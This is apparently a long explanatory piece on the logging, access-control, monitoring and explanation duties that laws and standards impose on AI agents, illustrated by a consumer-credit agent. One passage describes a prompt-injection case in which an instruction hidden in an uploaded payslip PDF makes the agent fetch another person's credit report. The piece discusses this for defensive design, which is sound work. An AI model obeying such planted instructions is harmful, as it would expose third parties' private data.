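# Documentation and monitoring obligations for AI agents: what laws, standards and guidance require

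## Agents, records and the kinds of rules that apply

Documentation and monitoring obligations for AI agents require organisations to record what an agent does, limit what it can access, monitor it while it runs and explain its results. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or other systems and acting on the results. The rules come from security standards, data protection and consumer law, the European Union's AI Act and a growing body of guidance on managing AI. Legislators and standards bodies wrote most of these rules with human users, fixed programs or models that return one prediction at a time in mind.

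### From one prediction to many steps

A static model has fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) and a fixed role. It returns one output for each input and takes no action itself. A conventional credit-scoring model, for example, receives figures about an applicant and returns a score. Anyone who later has the same input and version of the model can run it again and get the same score.

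An agent also usually contains a model with fixed weights, but it differs in the system around the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself (it sends an email, makes a payment, edits a database), and adjusts its plan based on the results. The paper treats tool calls as the critical difference from a language model on its own. Usage is looser elsewhere. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that definitions vary but tend to stress autonomy, goals and long, complex tasks. The AI Act does not define agents, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them.

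An AI agent works in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a system that takes in instructions, fetches further context based on them, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. The system may call the model many times along the way. The NIST project excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, and language models that work only from their training data.

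*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern that each tool call inside the loop follows. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and emits a structured request. A host program carries out the request and returns the result, which may change what the model requests next. The model therefore never accesses the database itself, and the host program is a natural place to log or refuse the request. The paper defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or act on information, so a lookup counts even if it changes nothing.

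Memory and delegation also complicate the record. An agent with memory keeps information from earlier steps or tasks and uses it later, so it could treat two identical applications a month apart differently even if nobody had changed the model. Delegation is the passing of authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another, as when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent that does one piece and reports back. Surapani and colleagues trace a chain from the user, through the organisation that runs the agent, to the main agent, the sub-agent and finally the tool. They warn that a sub-agent may bring its own memory, hidden instructions and credentials. Knowing which credential opened the database therefore does not establish who authorised the request.

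How badly this strains existing law is a matter of dispute. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, *Boiling the Frog* (2026)

 describes a shift from isolated model output to persistent action in a working environment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) goes further: the AI Act sorts systems by risk before they reach the market, and this is a poor fit for agents, whose risks are neither static nor fully settled by then. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already covers these risks in principle and that the hard work lies in applying it. For records the milder view looks right. A duty to log events applies to an agent as easily as to a scoring model, and the difficulty is deciding which events to log.

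### The credit agent

Suppose a private individual applies to a lender in the EU for an ordinary consumer loan. An agent handles the application in five steps:

1. It reads the credit application.
2. It queries a credit bureau, a company that holds people's borrowing and repayment histories.
3. It hands a check of the applicant's documents, such as payslips and bank statements, to a sub-agent.
4. It computes affordability: whether the applicant's income, after expenses and existing debts, leaves enough for the repayments.
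5. It declines the application and sends the letter.

No employee looks at the file before the letter goes out. A software company developed the agent and its sub-agent, and sells the agent under its own name for consumer lending. The company is therefore the provider under the AI Act, and the lender is the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority.

A static credit-scoring model would have done only part of step 4, turning the applicant's figures into a score. Employees or fixed programs would have read the form, ordered the bureau report, checked the payslips, compared the score with a cut-off and sent the letter. Most of those handovers would have left some record in the lender's files. When one agent does all five steps, that record exists only if someone has set up the system to create it.

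Step 4 also makes the agent a high-risk AI system, the category with the most extensive duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include the example of a system that scores a person's creditworthiness to support a decision on consumer credit. The Commission would exclude travel and leisure loans. Having an employee approve each refusal would not in itself change the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose.

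The sub-agent in step 3 is harder to classify. The European Commission places tools whose main purpose is detecting fraud, such as forged payslips, outside the high-risk credit category, even if their output later feeds a credit assessment. But it would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and it extends this to agents that work through linked actions. Treating the sub-agent as part of the larger system seems the better fit, because it comes with the product and its check supports a credit decision. A lender that relied on the fraud exception to leave step 3 out of its records would be taking a risk.

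A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, as the European Commission warns. This could have happened to the lender if it had taken a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk and changed its purpose to deciding on loans.

### Four duties and the records behind them

Four duties recur across the rules. Recording means keeping an account of what the system did. Access control means deciding who may use a system and what the system may reach, ideally by least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs. Continuous monitoring means checking a system while it operates, as often as the risk warrants, rather than testing it once before release. Explanation means giving reasons for an output to the person it affects, or to an authority that asks.

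The duties depend on one another. Someone monitoring the credit agent needs records to examine, and so does an employee who has to explain the refusal three months later. Access control is harder to separate from the other duties than it used to be. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can establish least privilege when it may not be able to predict an agent's actions at deployment. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which every consequential action is reliably traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

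"Records" covers several things, including event logs, which are automatically produced, time-stamped records of what happens in a system. The AI Act's logging rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime.

An agent trace is the ordered log of one agent run, covering instructions, model calls, tool calls, results and approvals. Unlike an ordinary event log, it shows how the entries are connected. The lender's server log may show only that a bureau query was made at 10:02, while a trace links that query to a particular application, the instruction before it and the calculation after it. A lender could have a record of every event and still have no trace, for instance if the sub-agent's entries were stored on the software company's servers under a different reference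 number.

Technical documentation is the file that describes how a system was designed, tested and is meant to be used. Under Recital 71 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the file covers the system's capabilities and limitations, algorithms, data, testing and risk management, and automatic logs are a further requirement. The provider must keep the file up to date, but the file describes the system in general. A reader could learn from it that the credit agent should query the bureau once per application, but would need the logs to find out that the agent queried twice for one application and used the older report.

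### How much force each rule has

The same sentence, such as "the organisation shall keep logs", can appear in a statute, a voluntary standard or non-binding guidance, but its consequences differ greatly between them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU AI Act | Public authorities and courts | Fines and orders to correct the fault |
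| Harmonised standard | EN 18286, on quality management | Whoever checks compliance with the law behind it | No penalty as such, but the provider must show compliance another way |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management | An independent certification body, at the organisation's request | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| Supervisory guidance | The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI | The authority, when it applies the law | No penalty as such, but a harder argument with the authority |
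| Voluntary framework | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Nothing by itself |

Binding EU law mainly consists of regulations, such as the AI Act, which apply directly, and directives, which oblige each member state to pass its own law. Member states had to apply their national rules under the new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. Where they have done so, the applicant in the example can already ask the lender for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, under Article 18(8) of the directive (reproduced by the legal site Lawplayer). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, whose high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

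National market surveillance authorities will enforce those duties, and anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to them, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Fines for breaches of operators' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Article 99 as published by Mishcon de Reya. Each member state sets its own penalties within these limits, so the fine for the same missing log may differ between countries.

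A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and following it creates a presumption of compliance with the legal requirements it covers. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, but it became applicable as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. It was still the only harmonised standard for the Act in October, when the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps updated, recorded that CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management, so a software company that follows it gains no presumption that its agent's logs meet the Act's requirements.

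ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the harmonised standards, as Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, although it also deals with the management of AI and companies can be certified to it. The EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act. A certificate may satisfy a customer, but it creates no presumption of conformity before a market surveillance authority.

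Guidance has more practical weight than its formal status suggests. The European Commission states that its guidelines on high-risk systems are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the guidelines to be a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities are also expected to follow. A lender may disagree with the Commission about its sub-agent, but it should be ready to explain why.

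NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its AI Risk Management Framework. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues has even less force because it is a draft, with questions open for public response until 2 April 2026. Voluntary documents gain force when someone adopts them. For example, if the lender's contract with the software company required a full trace of every run, in line with a voluntary framework, a missing trace would breach the contract.

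## Security audit logs and access control, from the 1980s to today

In December 1985 the US Department of Defense (1985) issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. It graded computer systems from D, the lowest class, to A1, according to how far the military could trust them with classified and other sensitive information. The criteria were mandatory for the department's own security evaluations, and manufacturers used them as a guide to the features military buyers wanted.

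Individual accountability started at class C2. A C1 system had to make users log in before they did anything else. A C2 system also had to give every person a unique identity and be able to link that identity to each auditable action. For each event, it had to record the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Login entries also had to include the origin, such as the terminal, and entries for opening or deleting a file had to include the file's name.

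The system had to protect this trail from tampering and let an administrator pick out any one user's actions. The department wanted only selected events logged, to keep costs down and make analysis easier. The aim was to trace actions that affected security to "the responsible party". *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a companion volume, also gives individual accountability as the objective.

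The Orange Book's basic statement of what a secure system does also covers software, in the phrase authorised individuals "or processes operating on their behalf". In 1985 such a process was usually a program that someone had started and that followed its code, so an investigator who knew who that person was had most of the information that mattered.

### NIST SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls, which are specific measures that an organisation adopts and an auditor can check. The catalogue is in its fifth revision, and Release 5.2.0 is dated 27 August 2025. In the controls on event logging (AU-2), log content (AU-3) and continuous monitoring (CA-7), that release changed only the lists of related controls. According to SaltyCloud's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, one of the release's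 three additions concerns logging syntax, an electronic format for security records.

US federal agencies must use the catalogue. The Department of Education's *System and Information Integrity Standards* (2025) cite the federal rule that makes the catalogue the baseline, and apply the department's own standards to contractors and cloud services. Cloud companies that want federal customers go through FedRAMP, the government's authorisation programme, which now sorts services into classes. Elevate Consult equates Class B with the old low baseline and Class C with the moderate one; Class D has the most demanding controls. An EU lender has no duty to follow any of this, although a contract may require it to.

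AU-2, a control in the audit family (AU), requires an organisation to list the types of event its system can log, choose which to log, and explain why those are enough to investigate an incident afterwards. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces this control. In its commentary, on STIGViewer, NIST tells organisations to consider the steps in "distributed, transaction-based processes". That describes an agent run quite well, so a lender that logged only the final letter would struggle to justify its choice of events.

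AU-3 then specifies what each entry must contain. Its six fields are similar to the 1985 fields, as a possible entry for the credit agent's bureau query shows. The entry names a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person.

| AU-3 field | Orange Book, class C2 | Entry for the bureau query |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Required | Read request to credit bureau |
| Time | Required | 10:02:14 UTC |
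| Location | Not listed | Lender's loan-processing server |
| Source | For logins only | The agent's host program |
| Outcome | Success or failure | Success, one report returned |
| Identities involved | The user, plus the name of any file opened or deleted | Service account "loan-agent"; applicant's file number |

The entry complies because NIST's commentary in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* allows a process identifier as well as a user identifier. On its own, though, the entry is an isolated event, not part of a trace. The extension AU-3(1), which applies from Class C upwards, requires the organisation to define further fields. The lender could use it to add a run number that links the query to the affordability calculation. Another extension, AU-3(3), limits the personal information in log entries, but no FedRAMP class includes it.

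Among the family's other controls, AU-12 requires the system to generate the chosen entries, AU-8 ties their time stamps to Coordinated Universal Time, and AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails. AU-9 requires protection against unauthorised access, changes and deletion, though cryptographic protection is required only at Class D. AU-6 requires regular review, and AU-11 requires the organisation to keep the entries for a period it sets itself.

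Two Class D controls come closest to requiring an agent trace. AU-12(1) calls for a single audit trail across the whole system, with entries aligned in time. But the order of entries does not establish what caused each step, and if the agent handles two applications at once, their steps will be mixed together. AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions, which FedRAMP says must include approving and sending data. The Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) also reserve AU-10 for high-impact systems. A lender could meet AU-10 for the refusal letter by proving that the agent's account sent it, but this would not identify anyone who decided to refuse the application.

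FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* sets out the access control (AC) family. AC-2 covers who manages each account, what it may do, who approves it and when to disable it. AC-3 requires the system to enforce those permissions. AC-6 requires least privilege, including for "processes acting on behalf of users". At Class D, AC-6(8) also prevents software from running with higher privileges than the user who runs it, unless the organisation has documented an exception. That rule fits the credit agent poorly, because the applicant's form starts the run and the applicant has no privileges in the lender's systems.

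The identification family (IA) has a similar gap. IA-2, in FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)*, requires an organisation to identify each of its users and to associate that identity with the processes acting for them. IA-9 requires services and applications to identify themselves before they communicate, so it fits an agent that queries a credit bureau. But according to trackr.live's *IA — Identification and Authentication*, IA-9 is in no baseline, so it applies only if an organisation or an overlay adds it. An overlay is a ready-made adaptation of the catalogue to one kind of system, and NIST plans several for AI agents.

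NIST's wording has moved from people towards entities in general. The previous revision of SP 800-171, its requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, required organisations to trace actions to individual users "so they can be held accountable for their actions". The current text, in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, instead requires the six AU-3 fields, the last of which covers subjects, objects and entities as well as individuals. This makes an agent easier to record, but an entry may now be complete without naming a person.

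### Continuous monitoring

The standard account of continuous monitoring is SP 800-137, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011). It defines continuous monitoring as staying aware of security, weaknesses and threats in order to make decisions about risk. NIST's glossary entry, *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, says that checks must be frequent enough to support those decisions, and NIST's commentary on CA-7, at myctrl.tools, adds that different controls may need different frequencies.

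SP 800-137 is mainly about whether controls work. According to beSpacific's *NIST Publishes Guide for Monitoring Security in Information Systems*, it judges effectiveness by whether an organisation has implemented its controls correctly and whether they meet its needs, given the risk it will tolerate. CA-7, as set out in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*, requires organisations to monitor their controls under a strategy that includes metrics, frequencies, repeated assessments, responses to findings and reports to named staff. CA-7(4) adds monitoring of changes, which matters for an agent whose provider may replace the model or rewrite its instructions.

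SI-4, as set out in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, requires monitoring the system for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use, and analysing anomalies. If the lender adopted both controls, CA-7 would require it to check that the agent still cannot open other customers' files after a software update, and SI-4 would require it to detect an anomaly such as 4,000 bureau queries on a night when 50 people applied. Both controls concern security and privacy rather than the quality of decisions, so an agent that kept to its permissions could pass both even if it got every affordability calculation wrong.

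Many of these controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review a log. FedRAMP used to fill in many of them, but in 2026 it removed most of its values. It argued that providers had come to treat each minimum as a ceiling, so that when they were told to do something every 30 days, they promised 30 days even if they did it daily. The argument is sound, but customers now have to read what each provider has chosen. The indicators in FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) still require providers to keep a list of the event types they log and to use centralised, tamper-resistant logging.

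### ISO/IEC 27001 and the Statement of Applicability

Outside the US government, the usual reference is ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* reports that the standard's Annex A has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition. A 2024 amendment on climate change did not change the controls.

Five of them matter most here:

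- **5.18, access rights:** the organisation grants, reviews, changes and removes access according to its own policy.
- **8.2, privileged access:** it restricts and manages powerful rights, such as an administrator's. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, covers software components and services as well as people.
- **8.15, logging:** it produces, stores, protects and analyses logs of activities, exceptions, faults and other relevant events, in the wording given by AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.15*.
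- **8.16, monitoring:** it watches networks and systems for unusual behaviour, as Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* summarises it.
- **8.17, clock synchronisation:** it sets its systems' clocks to an approved time source. ISMS.online gives the reason: without accurate time, an organisation cannot give investigators or regulators a reliable account of who did what.

These controls are much shorter than NIST's. Open Security Architecture links every NIST control from AU-7 through AU-12 to control 8.15, which is a single sentence that doesn't list log fields or set a retention period.

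The Statement of Applicability makes it possible for an auditor to test such a brief control. High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* quotes clause 6.1.3 of the standard, which requires the statement to list the necessary controls, justify including them, record whether the organisation has implemented each one, and justify leaving out any control in Annex A. Visma Verzuim, a Dutch software company, published a *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) with columns for whether each control applies, the justification and the control's status.

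Suppose the lender's statement marks 8.15 as applicable and implemented. The auditor can ask for the logging policy behind that entry, choose some loan applications and check whether the logs contain what the policy requires. If the policy requires only a daily summary, the agent can pass by producing one. The auditor could still object that the lender's risk assessment requires more, so the case for a full trace is best made in the risk assessment.

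DQS, a certification body, notes that organisations may also select measures from sources other than Annex A, so the lender could add its own control on delegation to sub-agents. The scope of certification also matters. Visma Verzuim's certification covers customer information in the development, hosting, support and sale of its online products, along with the company's own information. A lender's certificate would have little bearing on the credit agent if its scope left out the systems the agent runs on.

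### Cards, health records, service companies and banks

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds businesses through their contracts with banks and card networks. Requirement 10 of version 4.0.1, issued in June 2024, is more specific than anything in Annex A. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AU-2* lists some of the events that businesses must log, including all user access to cardholder data, access to the logs themselves, failed access attempts, and the creation and deletion of system-level objects. Each entry must record the user, event type, time, outcome, origin and affected resource. Businesses must keep these logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis.

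Under Requirement 10, businesses must log everything done by individuals with administrative access, including any "interactive use" of application or system accounts. The interactive use clause covers people who log in through accounts meant for software. It now looks dated, because an AI agent is software that uses its own account as intended but chooses its actions almost as freely as a person would.

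US health care has a much looser rule, the 2003 Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information, but lets the organisation choose which events and fields to record. A separate provision sets a six-year retention period for required documentation but does not name audit logs specifically. The access provision fits AI agents better because it covers "persons or software programs" with access rights. The health department proposed a stricter version of the rule in January 2025.

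SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In the credit example, the software company is more likely to have one than the lender. Criteria CC6.1 to CC6.3 cover access, including least privilege. CC7.1 and CC7.2 call for procedures to detect security events and for monitoring of anomalies that point to malicious acts. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW AU-3* connects these two criteria to AU-3. The criteria don't specify log fields or a retention period. A Type 2 report is better evidence than a Type 1 report because it tests whether controls worked over a period, while a Type 1 report covers a single date.

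The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding regulation, has applied to banks in the EU since 17 January 2025. Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 sets out the details on logging. A bank must log events concerning access and identity, capacity, changes to systems, IT operations and network traffic. It must also protect the logs from tampering, detect logging failures and synchronise clocks. The bank sets the retention period itself, based on its objectives, the reason for logging and its risk assessment. DORA's list of covered firms does not include consumer lenders as such, so a lender that is not a bank may fall outside it.

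DORA's access rules, in Articles 20 and 21 of the same delegated regulation, require banks to identify people and systems uniquely, limit shared accounts, and make sure that the user behind any action can always be identified. A bank that ran its credit agent, sub-agent and nightly reports through one service account would have trouble justifying that to a supervisor.

### What the rules assume about users and programs

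Security logging works best when an account belongs either to an accountable person or to a predictable program. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the software holding the credentials may be neither the user who requested the task nor the actor that chose the action. This revives an old security weakness called the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses authority that the requester does not have. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in a PDF payslip telling the agent to fetch someone else's credit report. If the agent complied, the credit bureau would receive a valid credential and the log would record a successful query.

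Organisations have used service accounts for decades and already put a named employee in charge of each. That still works for an agent. The employee is responsible for the account in general, but cannot be presumed to have intended, or even known about, a particular query the agent makes.

Another assumption is that someone can list the permitted actions in advance. NIST doubts this for agents in its draft concept paper on agent identity, but the difficulty depends on the agent. The credit agent has only five steps, so the lender can block everything else. It is harder to specify whose report the agent may fetch, and how often. Surapani and colleagues want a check at every tool call instead of one broad permission at the start. The host program could then compare the name in each query with the name on the application. They list limiting the combined effect of many individually permissible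 actions among the main unsolved problems. Listing permitted actions is much harder for a general-purpose assistant with a web browser, since a list of everything it might need would exclude very little.

None of the field lists above includes the reason for an action. That was sensible when an investigator could ask the employee or read the program's code, but an agent's code does not contain the reason for a particular choice, and running the agent again may produce a different result. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), describing their own tracing product in *Traccia*, argue that without a detailed trace nobody can recover the reasoning behind an agent's action, and so nobody can audit its compliance afterwards. The claim about audits is too strong. An ordinary log can still prove that the agent opened a file it had no right to open, although it cannot show why the agent treated a bonus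 as regular income.

Many of the older controls work the same way whether the account holder is a clerk or an agent: synchronised clocks, tamper protection, alerts when logging fails, prompt removal of unused accounts, and refusal by the bureau's server when a credential lacks permission. Least privilege and anomaly detection also still apply, but the lender has to redefine them for agents by deciding which arguments a tool call may contain and what counts as normal daily activity for an agent that runs around the clock.

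Separation of duties is the hardest of these controls to apply to AI agents. AC-5 asks organisations to document individuals' duties and divide access to match, and the ISO version, in Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls*, requires them to keep conflicting duties apart. In a manual process, one employee might check the payslips and another approve or refuse the loan. The credit agent has a separate sub-agent for documents, but if both run on the same model with the same credentials and one accepts a forged payslip, the other may well accept it too. Separate credentials would stop the sub-agent from sending letters, but they would not provide the independent check that the rule was meant to secure.

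## Reasons and records for automated decisions, 1974 to 2026

None of the log fields in the security standards captures the reasons for a decision. A separate line of law, which began with lending, covers those reasons. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned discrimination in credit, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, describes the purpose of this duty in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can correct a mistake or improve their credit.

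### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, the binding rule that implements the act, normally gives a lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes what the written notice of a refusal must contain: the decision, some standard details, and either the specific reasons or an offer to supply them within 30 days if the applicant asks within 60 days.

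The CFPB explains that the reasons a lender gives must be the factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason, nor is a reference to internal policy or the closest item on a sample form. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must say so, even if the applicant cannot see the connection. A short list of true factors is enough, because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

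If a US lender used the credit agent, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" could be an adequate reason. It would be inadequate if the sub-agent had also flagged a payslip as forged and the agent had given that flag great weight. Under the CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, a lender that has enough information to decide and then refuses credit cannot give missing information as the reason. If the agent assessed an application without the third payslip and refused it, its letter could not cite the missing payslip as the reason.

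Regulation B recognises statistically sound credit scoring systems and classes every other method of assessment as "judgmental". An agent that reads documents and weighs them with a language model appears to be judgmental, although it is software. The official commentary on judgmental systems ties the reasons to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", but when an agent decides, there is no such person. The sensible reading is that the reasons must match what the agent reviewed. With a simple scorecard, the lender can calculate how many points the applicant lost on each factor. With an agent, the lender has to work from the trace, and it is hard to establish whether the agent's stated reasons are the true ones.

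For consumer credit, Regulation B also requires a lender to keep, for 25 months after the notice, the application, the notice and any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application. That plainly covers the bureau report and probably the sub-agent's findings. A lender that deleted intermediate results after a week would have to argue that it had not used them.

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not make credit decisions with algorithms too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for those decisions, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. It was also wary of tools that explain a model's output afterwards, because they only approximate the model and the lender must be able to validate the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against relying on the checklist in the sample forms.

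Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both, along with dozens of other guidance documents, from 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave general reasons, saying that it now issued guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center points out in its summary of the notice (2025) that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the withdrawn documents.

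Lenders' duties change little in practice, because the circulars interpreted the act, Regulation B and the official interpretations, all of which still require specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB is now less likely to pursue a lender for failing to give them, but states and other federal regulators share much of the CFPB's jurisdiction, according to the Federal Register notice. Applicants can also sue under ECOA.

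### Model risk at banks

Bank supervisors worried instead that a bank might lose money by trusting a bad model or misusing a good one. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. They asked banks to document models in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions.

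Under SR 11-7, a bank validated a model by assessing whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. People independent of the developers had to do the critical work, and the bank had to review each model at least once a year. This approach suits a static credit-scoring model well, since a bank can take 10,000 old scores and check how many of those borrowers repaid.

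SR 11-7 is no longer in force either. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. It keeps independent challenge, the three elements of validation and the expectation that banks understand models they buy from vendors. But its tone is much softer. It describes a model inventory as common industry practice and says little more about documentation than that it helps. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

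A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls under its general risk management. If a large US bank's credit agent called a conventional scorecard to compute affordability, SR 26-2 would cover the scorecard but not the agent that decided which income figure to enter, though an error in that decision could do just as much damage.

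The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) issued the same guidance to national banks, rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Reuters found in June 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported, that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts and without requiring particular practices.

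On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, published with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents despite the bulletin's title. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses it has in mind. It suggests classifying a system by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. For the credit agent, this is a better test than SR 26-2's definition of a model because it depends on what the system can do.

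Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's components. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take and when a person must step in. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Documentation and auditability are a separate component, under the heading of assurance.

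Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that banks need not assess themselves against it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework's list of topics, because its examiner is likely to consult it. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published their own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

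Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, expressly defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods, with no exclusion for generative or agentic systems. It was issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk based partly on its autonomy, and match documentation, review and monitoring to that rating from design to retirement. E-23 is supervisory guidance, so a breach carries no automatic fine, but OSFI expects institutions to follow it and can press those that don't. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) noted in July that firms had less than a year to get ready to show how their AI makes decisions.

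### When an agent's activity becomes a business record

US securities firms have older and stricter duties to keep records. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, and many other records for longer. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system with an audit trail that can be used to recreate the original. A separate rule requires investment advisers to keep records, usually for five years.

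Neither the SEC nor FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had issued a retention rule specific to AI by August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers on the panel it covers thought the existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The disagreement is mostly about which of the many things an AI system produces count as records.

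*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) discusses which AI outputs and exchanges firms must keep. It was written by three lawyers from Reed Smith and an employee of Smarsh, which sells archiving software. Craparo says that whether an output is a record depends on how it is used. An output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. FINRA treats a chatbot's exchanges with the public as communications, so firms must keep them. Diana thinks it is much harder to argue that firms must capture the internal use of chatbots and agents. Craparo points out that the duty to keep communications is not limited to final versions, and that firms struggle to tell whether an exchange with an AI tool is a communication or more like a search.

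Diana reports that many financial firms accept more risk here than they normally would because their lawyers do not want to obstruct the use of AI. Some keep Microsoft Copilot output in their ordinary office system, outside the protected archive, with a longer retention period so they have it if a regulator asks. This is prudent but incomplete, because if the material turns out to be a required record, the firm will have kept it in the wrong form. Cruz, from Smarsh, warns that firms that cannot capture AI output may push employees towards unapproved tools. Smarsh has an obvious interest in that argument, but the risk is real.

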